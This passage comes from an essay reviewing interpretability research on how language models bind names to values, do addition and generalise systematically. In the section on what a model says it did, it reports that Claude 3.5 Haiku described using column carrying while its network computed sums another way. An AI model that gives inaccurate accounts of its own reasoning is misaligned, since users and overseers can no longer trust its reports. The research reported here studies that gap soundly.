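Li and Webb, whose networks learned ABA patterns from scratch, also trained networks to attach values to names. Given an input like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to answer "tall", though the real inputs were arbitrary tokens in new pairings. After a swap like the one in their other experiments, the answer changed as predicted in only 23 per cent of cases with a vocabulary of 5 tokens, but in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. The figure fell from 100 to 44 per cent when each token served only as a name or only as an attribute during training. A network without attention also reached 100 per cent, so varied data mattered more than the transformer's design, as it had with ABA.

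Ordinary English mostly uses different words for names and for people's attributes, much as in the condition that scored 44 per cent, so pretrained models probably learn their labels from other kinds of variety in their data. Li and Webb's task also had only two pairs, so a label had to distinguish only the first from the second, whereas a memory address has to distinguish many more items.

### Following a chain of assignments

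Wu and colleagues gave a network a task much closer to what a computer's memory does. Each of their programs has 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or another letter, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". A final line asks for the value of one letter, such as z. The answer is between one and four steps away, and the other lines contain chains that lead elsewhere or branch off the correct one. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights only on 450,000 of these programs.

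At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12 per cent right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it usually answered with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This shortcut often worked, since the program that generated the data tended to start long chains early. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent. Five more training runs went through the same phases. When the researchers left 10 per cent of the letter-digit combinations out of the training data and added them to the test, the network did about as well as before, so it had not just memorised which letters go with which digits.

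To trace the digit through the network, the researchers changed the 8 to another digit in a copy of the program, then moved vectors from the copy into the original, one position at a time. Between layers 6 and 9, the value passed from the 8 to the "b" in "q = b" and on to the "q" in "z = q", and from there to the question. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of having a separate part for each step. The researchers also found ten directions that carried the digit and 26 that carried the letter. Swapping only the digit directions changed the answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the letter directions did so in 87 per cent. The name and value can therefore be changed separately, like an address and its contents.

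Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses its residual stream as addressable memory. But the network also kept its earlier shortcut after learning this mechanism. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has more than one step, the network usually copies the digit directly from that line to the question in an early layer. In programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, it often fails on these cases while still getting the others right. A machine that looked up addresses would do equally well wherever the answer was.

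The network also solved chains of up to 13 steps, far longer than any in training, unless the answer was on one of the first two lines. This is good evidence of a general method, though perhaps weaker than it looks. If the programs kept their usual 16 assignments, a 13-step chain left only three lines for other digits, so the network had few wrong answers to choose from.

When the researchers trained probes to read the values of all the letters from a single vector, the best probe got only 31 per cent of the assigned values right. The bindings are probably spread across the lines, each at its own position, with no single position holding them all. The researchers suggest instead that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. That can't be quite right, because information in this network flows only forwards and the question comes last, so the network has processed every line before anything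 indicates which letter matters.

### Position, name and pointer

Two pairs or a few short chains don't put much strain on a memory. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups such as "Ann loves ale" in nine pretrained models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They found that the models combine three signals to retrieve an item:

- *positional*: the answer is in the second group;
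- *lexical*: the answer is whatever goes with Ann;
- *reflexive*: the answer is the item at the end of a pointer, which that item itself created earlier.

In normal text the three signals lead to the same item. To separate them, the researchers ran a model on one prompt and copied the vector at its last token into a run on another:

| Prompt | Groups, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vector | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |
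| Prompt that receives it | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |

If the copied vector means "second group", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". To rule out that the vector already contained the word "pie" itself, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which was nowhere in the other prompt. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later. So at the earlier layer the vector held only a pointer, and the other prompt had no "cod" for it to point to.

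A model needs pointers because attention lets each word's vector draw only on that word and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", no information about tea can reach the vector at "Tim", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a "Tim" marked with tea. Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to the vector at "tea" and retrieves it from there when answering the question. Accordingly, the models relied more on the reflexive signal when the answer came first in its group and more on the lexical signal when it came last.

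Earlier studies with two or three groups had found that position explained nearly everything. With 20 groups, position still decided the answer near the beginning and the end of the list, but in the middle it did so in only about 20 per cent of cases. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, because the positional signal had blurred. The blurring got worse as the list grew. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B in a formula for the score of group $i$:

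$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R].$$

The positional term is a bell curve centered on group $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest when $i_P$ is near the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each contribute at only one group. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version using only exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

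These figures come from tests in which researchers made the signals conflict, so they are not error rates for normal use. Gemma answered reliably when position agreed with the stronger of the other two signals. But when up to 10,000 tokens of filler separated the groups, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

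### How close this comes to addressed memory

In several of these experiments, researchers could change a label or its value without changing the other. The networks also follow pointers, and they can copy a value they have never seen paired with a given name. These are central features of addressed memory, and the networks learned them in training without anyone building them in.

The retrieval itself works differently. A computer goes straight to cell 5012, whereas an attention head compares its query with every key, so similar labels compete. Suppose the right item's score is 2 higher than that of each competitor. By the attention formula, with one competitor the right item gets a share of

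$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\approx0.88,$$

but with 19 competitors it gets only $e^2/(e^2+19)\approx0.28$. The right item is still ahead, but most of what the head retrieves now comes from the others. To get back to 0.88, the lead has to grow from 2 to about 5, which is difficult if the labels are also getting closer together. Real models use several heads and signals, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a memory of this kind tends to get worse gradually as it fills.

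Transformers also update values differently from Smolensky and colleagues' hand-built network, which overwrites its entries. When a text first places a key in the red box and later in the blue one, a transformer can't erase the first statement, because later tokens do not change the vectors at earlier positions. Instead, it has to use the newer binding when it retrieves the key's location. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small set of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that does this. The heads pass the binding information along, and when a question names the item, the model uses the updated binding to find the answer. In Gemma, both the query and key vectors of these heads carry the binding, while in Llama it is mainly the key vectors.

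Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs small models can hold. Their prompts list names with a task for each, add some distracting text, and ask for one person's task. For models with up to three billion weights, they estimated the number of pairs $K_{50}$ at which recall falls halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. It grew with the number of weights $N$ roughly as

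$$K_{50}\propto N^{0.82},$$

so doubling the size of a model raised its capacity by about 77 per cent. One model with 1.3 billion weights, OPT-1.3B, reached the halfway point at 38 pairs. The trend rests on only 11 models from four families, and size is clearly not everything. In a coarser test, Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion weights all fell below the halfway level at between three and six pairs. These models are small and mostly old, so the numbers say little about the capacity of leading systems.

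The kind of error these networks make reveals more about whether they are symbol machines than their limited capacity does, since every real computer can run out of memory. A computer with a full memory may fail to store another item, but it does not return the contents of cell 5013 when asked for cell 5012 because the two are adjacent. Language models do confuse neighbouring items when their positional signal blurs, as one would expect if their labels are closer to Haugeland's coloured sand than to his poker chips.

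## Addition in one step, in written steps and by program

Addition has an exact rule for numbers of any length, so the way a model gets a sum wrong can show what it does in place of the rule. The schoolbook method goes through the columns from right to left. In each column $i$ it adds the two digits, $a_i$ and $b_i$, to the carry $c_i$ from the previous column, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest:

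$$y_i=(a_i+b_i+c_i)\bmod 10,\qquad c_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{10}\right\rfloor .$$

Here "mod 10" gives the remainder after division by 10, and the half-brackets round down.

Column addition starts with the units, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. Even the first digit can depend on the last column, since 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999 and 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. A model that writes only the answer has to compute such carries inside the network. If it writes out its working, it can start with the units and write down each carry.

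### A bag of heuristics

Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it answers "226 − 68 =" in one pass through its layers, with nowhere to write a carry. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how this model and three others do such sums in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different sum and observed how the answer changed. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position. The small networks in the second half of the layers then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons in each layer (1.5 per cent) account for most of their contribution.

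Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for those numbers. Others respond to an even first number, to a number in a certain range or to a result with certain digits. No single neuron has to identify 158, because several neurons that respond to broader patterns can do it together. Of the numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and a neuron that responded to results between 130 and 160 would raise the score of 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of simple patterns a "bag of heuristics".

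To test the idea, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and by less on other sums. Some accuracy remained because each sum fits several types. The sums that Llama got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was weaker.

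Each neuron in the bag of heuristics resembles a small if-then rule, but none is a rule for addition. Deleting the carry step from an addition program would make every sum that needs a carry wrong and leave the rest correct, whereas deleting one type of neuron makes many answers somewhat less reliable. The classification is also loose, since a neuron counted as an example of a pattern if at least 60 per cent of the relevant sums matched. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with a separate token for each digit might add differently, because the schoolbook method needs separate digits.

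### Numbers on circles

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must get at least a rough result from somewhere. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models represent the numbers they add. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0. In all three, the vector for a number $a$ contains a direction along which larger numbers lie further out, and several circles. The position on each circle is

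$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\qquad T=2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a full turn. On the circle with ten steps, 6, 36 and 96 all have the same position, so this circle records the last digit. A circle and a straight line together make a helix, like a spiral staircase.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. Each step on the ten-step circle is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. On the hundred-step circle, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

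The large circle alone seems to give the answer, but *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the AI research company Goodfire, suggests that the small circles make up for its lack of precision. On the large circle, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the two-step circle they are on opposite sides.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices of both numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into a token. To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark put the vector of one number into a run on another, which raised the score of the corresponding answer by up to 8.3. An exact mathematical helix fitted to the vectors raised it by up to 7.2, so the helix contains most of what matters for addition. But they could not isolate the step that combines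 the two angles. They suspect that the network uses something like the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

The account also fits Llama less well than the other two models.

The trigonometric and bag-of-heuristics explanations are largely compatible, because the first describes what the vectors contain and the second describes what individual neurons do with it. A neuron that responds to even numbers can get its information from the two-step circle, and one that responds to a last digit can get it from the ten-step circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

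The same mechanism also handles questions that do not look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved halfway round it. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, helps with both month questions and ordinary sums, with separate clusters for separate circles. When the researchers forced a different sum, the month changed to match, though this required enlarging the circles to many times their natural size.

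Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for sums in symbols, in word problems and in Python code. Switching off the shared neurons impaired performance in all three formats, while switching off equally many random ones had little effect. In another experiment, they took sums that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The second result is weaker than it looks, because both runs used the same two numbers and the copied activity may have contained the right answer.

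An adding component that works the same way for apples, months and lines of code is a little like a subroutine in an ordinary program. At least for small numbers, it is closer to a general rule than a collection of memorised sums would be.

### What a model says it did

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and what is in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

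When asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, and the researchers found no sign of it in the network. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition and to do it separately. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and it learned to add because adding helped it predict numbers in all kinds of text.

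The component for 6 plus 9 was also active in text unlike a mathematics lesson, such as a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal. That volume appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this component's activity with that of the component for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The network therefore has something like a table of one-digit sums that it uses in very different contexts. The experiment changed which entry the network used but did not rewrite the table.

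People who use the schoolbook method also rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums. Claude's description was accurate about the table but wrong about the carry. A model can evidently output a correct rule for a task it does another way, so its explanation is poor evidence that it uses the rule.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Numbers below 1,000 are an easy test, since a model could do well on them with approximations and a few tables. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) made 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write only the answer. They counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Every model without outside tools still got much worse as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

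Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as though one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456, or 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would almost never happen by chance.

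The other kind of mistake is a wrong borderline carry, where the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. Failing to carry in 11 + 19, for example, gives an answer in the twenties instead of 30. Most of Claude's errors were wrong borderline carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

Misalignment depends partly on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, which can leave one or two digits over at the end, and GPT-5 was more accurate when none were left over. Claude and GPT-4o, which also use groups of three, most often misaligned digits by three places, and the Gemini models most often by one. But models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall, so large tokens are not the underlying cause. The mistake resembles the confusion between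 neighbouring items in long lists and may have a similar cause, but Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models.

For the borderline carries, they proposed a very simple model. Suppose a sum contains $n$ of them and the language model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, regardless of how it did on the others. Then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-p)^n .$$

With a 2 per cent chance of error at each of 10 borderline carries, the chance of a correct answer is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82 per cent. About one column in five is borderline, so a sum with 10 borderline carries has roughly 50 digits. At 100 digits the chance falls to about 67 per cent. To test the formula, the researchers used sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of these a model handled correctly before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B, although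 several models did better than predicted on the last borderline carry.

The models nearly always carry correctly when a column total is close to 10, but they occasionally make a mistake, whereas a program with a faulty carry rule would make the same mistake every time. They also have far more trouble with totals of 9 and 10 than with 4 or 16, although a program that checks whether a total has reached 10 would handle all four equally well. Both facts suggest that the models compare a slightly uncertain estimate of the total with a threshold.

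The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have replaced them, so its error rates are out of date. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason before they reply, so some of their answers may not have come in one step.

### A carry that is not a whole number

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for such an estimate in Qwen 3 4B, a small model with a separate token for each digit. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined the vector from which it was about to write each digit of the answer. When three numbers are added, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2. In their account, the model does not work out this whole number column by column. It estimates a continuous quantity,

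$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots,$$

and rounds it down. Here $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total in the column after that, and so on, all without carries.

Take 123 + 392 + 136. To write the first digit of the answer, the model needs the carry into the hundreds. The tens add up to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 and the units to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, so

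$$\Phi=\frac{14}{10}+\frac{11}{100}=1.51,$$

which rounds down to 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and with the carry they make 6. The full answer is 651.

This sum is easy because 1.51 is far from the nearest whole number. In 163 + 382 + 154, the tens add up to 19 and the units to 9, so $\Phi$ is 1.99 and the carry is still 1. The answer is 699, but if the estimate is only slightly too high, the carry becomes 2 and the model begins its answer with a 7. Wen and colleagues assume that the estimate contains random noise with a typical size of $\sigma$. The probability of a wrong carry is then

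$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve exceeds $x$. A noise level of 0.05 fitted Qwen's errors best, which gives the following chances:

| $\Phi$ | Right carry | Predicted chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | practically zero |
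| 1.90 | 1 | 2% |
| 1.95 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.99 | 1 | 42% |

Qwen's real errors followed the same pattern, peaking where $\Phi$ was near a whole number, with very few halfway between. The borderline carries that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models also fall near a whole number, because when two numbers are added, a column total of 9 corresponds to a $\Phi$ between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 to a $\Phi$ between 1 and 1.1.

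If this account is right, the carry behaves like Haugeland's coloured sand, because raising $r_2$ by one adds only 0.01 to $\Phi$, which is too small to detect against noise of 0.05.

The errors alone do not prove that the model has a continuous quantity. A program with exact carries that looked only one or two columns ahead would fail on the same sums, because those are the sums in which distant columns matter. Wen and colleagues also have evidence from inside the network. Among vectors with the same column total, position varied smoothly with $\Phi$, and the errors lay in the gaps between groups with different carries. When the researchers pushed vectors towards a higher or lower carry, those in the gaps needed a smaller push than the rest to change the digit. But they did this in the last layer, where the vector already largely determines the next token. Moving it from the region for 4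 to the region for 5 would change the digit however the network had computed the vector.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that the carry is the weak point. They trained one probe to read the column total and another to estimate $\Phi$, then calculated each digit from the two. These digits were correct 86.7 per cent of the time, about as often as Qwen's own. Using the true carry instead of the estimate of $\Phi$ raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent, while using the true column total raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

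*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) set a stricter test for another small model, Olmo 3 7B. Probes could also read the carries from this model's activity. Dalton then took pairs of sums with different carries into one column and tried to transfer the carry from one sum to the other so that only that column's digit changed. One method achieved this in 1.6 per cent of cases in an early version of the model and 12.5 per cent in the final version. A second method never did, but the model was writing out its steps during the second test and may have recovered the original carry from the text. Nobody has yet changed a carry inside a language model and reliably seen the rest of the sum follow, as it would in a program that stores the carry as a variable.

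### What written steps change

A model that writes out its working can store the carry as a token instead of keeping it in a vector. In 478 + 356, it can write that 8 and 6 make 14, so the last digit is 4 and the carry is 1. The carry token is either "1" or "0", with no value in between. When the model reaches the tens, attention can fetch this token, and the model only has to compute 7 + 5 + 1. Each column has only 200 possible cases, since each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two. A network that handles these cases and tracks which column it is on could add numbers of any length that fits into its text window.

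Rounding to a token removes small errors before they build up, but it makes a wrong carry permanent unless the model goes back and checks. The method therefore helps only if each step is very reliable.

Dalton measured the benefit in Olmo 3 7B after three successive stages of training. The model first imitated good answers, then learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally practised on problems with answers that a program could check. Each version received sums of two, four and six digits, once with a request for the answer alone and once with a request for step-by-step working:

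| Version of the model | Answer alone | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| After comparisons | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| After practice | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the gain in the last row is statistically reliable, and even there, written steps corrected 32 answers but made 14 right answers wrong. The table covers only sums for which the model finished both replies. The final version sometimes kept writing until it ran out of space, especially on six-digit sums, so the practical benefit may be smaller than the table shows. Because the other sums are left out, each row covers a different set of sums, and the rows are not directly comparable.

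The quality of the written steps mattered more than which version read them. Dalton gave each version's steps to the other two to finish, and the final version's steps led to the most correct answers whichever version read them. The readers may have copied results already in the text, so this does not show that they calculated anything.

To find out whether the model uses the carries it writes, Dalton blocked attention to particular statements. Blocking a line that applied a carry, such as one stating that the hundreds are 2 + 4 + 1, did little more damage than blocking a random line, but the previous line usually contained the carry too. Blocking both lines disrupted the final version clearly more than blocking a random pair, so it seems to depend on what it has written. But other digits also changed, which would not happen if the two lines supplied only one carry.

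Other results make it doubtful that the model follows the schoolbook method even when it writes out its steps. Accuracy fell from 85.9 to 56.9 per cent in the final version, and from 81.6 to 22.7 per cent in the first, when the answer was written from right to left, although this should help a system that works through the columns in that order. Putting a vertical bar between the digits of the two numbers also lowered accuracy, although it makes the columns easier to see. These comparisons used different sums and mixed replies with and without working, but the drops are too large to dismiss. The model depends on familiar layouts, so it fails the fourth test for an explicit rule.

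All versions correctly answered at least 96.8 per cent of sums with long chains of carries, such as 9,999 + 1. They did worst on sums whose digits suggest carrying but which have no long chain, answering 65.6 to 73.8 per cent correctly. A system that reliably followed the column method would do at least as well on the second kind as on the first.

Training a model on the individual steps helps, but the model still makes many errors. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* trained a Llama model with three billion weights to multiply four- to six-digit numbers by a single digit in written steps. The model first practised the parts separately: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, extracting a digit and attaching a digit to the result. It performed each part correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, but got only 42.1 per cent of complete multiplications right. A model trained only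 on complete multiplications got 13.5 per cent right.

Small errors in the individual steps add up, but not enough to explain that many failures. If the errors were independent, a five-digit multiplication should succeed about 91 per cent of the time at the measured rates. Most of the failures must therefore have come from combining the steps, for example from losing track of the current digit or the unfinished result. Following a rule book also requires knowing which rule comes next, and that seems to have been harder for the network than applying any one rule.

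### Rules outside the network

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, and its errors nearly disappeared. It usually wrote a short Python program and copied out the result. Python adds whole numbers of any length by an explicit rule, with exact carries. If someone removed the carry from that rule, every sum that needs a carry would come out wrong, whether the numbers were small or large, familiar or unfamiliar. The four tests require this behaviour, and none of the networks showed it when adding on their own.

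The remaining errors occurred when Gemini did not use the program or miscopied its answer. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* likewise reports that calling outside programs often gives perfect results on simple tasks, but that models have difficulty nesting one call inside another. The outside program applies its rule without fail, but the network still has to choose the program, supply the right numbers and report the result.

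The work is divided differently for mathematical proofs, where the network can devise a proof and leave the checking to a program such as Lean. A proof in Lean consists of steps in a formal language, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows by one of a fixed list of rules. For example, from "if *n* is even, then *n* squared is even" and "*n* is even", it accepts "*n* squared is even". Its decision does not depend on how plausible a step looks or how often similar steps occur in textbooks.

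In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture had been one of the central open problems of theoretical computer science. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast solution. Lean checks only the written steps of the proof, whatever mixture of rules, heuristics and estimates the network used to produce them, and would check them the same way if a person had written them.

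## Whether recombining familiar parts requires a symbol system

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that only a symbol system explains it. This is the best-known argument against neural networks as models of the mind. If they are right, a language model that recombines words as freely as people do must contain a symbol system.

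### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with a difference between native speakers and tourists who learn from a phrase book. A tourist can learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can also say the other. This property, called systematicity, concerns how words combine and not vocabulary, since a native speaker can know the word "cat" without knowing the word "conifer".

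Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the claim from sentences to thoughts, arguing that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They are prepared to bet that animals are much the same, so an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

Symbol systems explain this easily. A grammar that allows any noun phrase on either side of "loves" produces "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Inference works the same way. A system that infers P from "P and Q" by detaching the first part does so whatever P and Q stand for.

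Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks offer no such explanation. One unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl and another for the thought that the girl loves John, and a network could have the first unit without the second. A network could also infer that John went to the store from a sentence about two or four people going there, but not from one about three. A designer could make sure that such units always come in pairs, but they replied that it is "not enough just to stipulate systematicity". They held that some mechanism must ensure it, and the only one they knew of was a symbol system.

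*Systematicity redux* and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) both set out the resulting dilemma for networks. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as models of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a symbol system, they are not an alternative to symbol systems.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that a system has explicit rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that a classical machine needs explicit symbols but not explicit rules. For example, a machine that parses sentences has to write out the structure of each sentence, but its designer can build the grammar into the circuits. A language model could therefore contain a symbol system in their sense and still fail the second test for an explicit rule, because it might have no stored instruction to consult.

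The third premise is also weaker than it looks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) defends the argument but concedes that symbol systems are systematic only by default. A designer could add a rule that lets "John" appear only before the verb, and the grammar would then produce "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A network, by contrast, needs something extra to be systematic, which training might supply. Li and Webb's networks came to treat every token alike when the vocabulary was large enough, although nobody had designed them to do so. This is the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but it works only with suitable data.

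Behaviour alone can't show which side of the dilemma a network is on. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences, built from two names and one verb. A speaker could use all four correctly from a list, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the structure of mental representations. Behavioural tests can show that a network is not systematic, but passing them does not explain why it behaves systematically.

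### "Jump twice"

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into actions, for example "walk twice" into WALK WALK. When they split the commands at random between training and testing, recurrent networks got more than 99 per cent of the new commands right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on many commands that combined the other verbs with words like "twice", but included "jump" only by itself. Anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network was right on only 1.2 per cent of the commands that combined "jump" with other words.

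Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen followed in 2020 with COGS, a benchmark in which networks translate English sentences into logical form. Most of its tests combine a known word with a known structure in a new way. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. A few tests require new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on sentences like those in training but 16 to 35 per cent on the tests overall, and they failed almost completely on the new structures.

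The two kinds of test measure different abilities. Putting "hedgehog" in a new position requires a slot that accepts any noun, whereas nesting clauses more deeply requires a procedure that can apply to its own output, as a grammar rule can when it puts one sentence inside another.

Some of the failures came from the benchmarks. In 2022 Arkil Patel and colleagues found that standard networks generalised almost perfectly to "jump" after simple changes to SCAN's training data, such as adding many more verbs. With only a handful of verbs, training does little to make a network treat them as a class. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts showed that incidental details of COGS's logical forms caused much of the difficulty. The notation numbers each variable by the position of a word, so a longer sentence can require numbers that the network never produced in training.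 When they used equivalent formulas without such details, ordinary networks got some of the seemingly impossible structures right, though these remained very hard.

### Practice at learning small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that a network could be as systematic as people if it practised. They gave a standard transformer thousands of exercises, each in a different invented language. In these languages some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on discs. An exercise might look like this:

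| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | blue |
| kiki | green |
| dax blicket | red red red |
| fep blicket | blue blue blue |
| kiki blicket | ? |

The answer is three green discs. In the next exercise "dax" might mean yellow and "blicket" might swap the words on either side of it, so the network had to work out the language from each exercise's examples. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning, or learning to learn. Goodale and Mascarenhas think it is closer to pretraining, because the weights stay fixed during the test. A language model does much the same when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

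The main comparison with people used a language with three operations. "After" reverses the order of the phrases on either side of it, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another. One colour word occurred only by itself in the examples, so using it in a longer phrase tested whether an operation would be applied to a word it had not appeared with. The 25 participants, who had no training beyond the examples, gave the right sequence of coloured discs about 81 per cent of the time. A network whose training included typical human mistakes was right about 82 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 58 per cent of the time. The network also tended to make the same kinds of mistake as people, such as producing one disc for each word.

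Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. On SCAN and COGS, however, their networks had familiar limits. They made errors on less than 1 per cent of the tests that put known words in new combinations, but failed every test that required longer outputs or new sentence structures.

### Yellow discs and nine repetitions

Goodale and Mascarenhas, who had first replied in 2023, examined the version of the network trained without human mistakes, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples of the three-operation language, replaced the question with 100 randomly generated ones, and tested each one under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

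One of the questions they examined more closely has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". The intended reading is

$$(\text{red surround blue})\ \text{after}\ (\text{blue thrice}),$$

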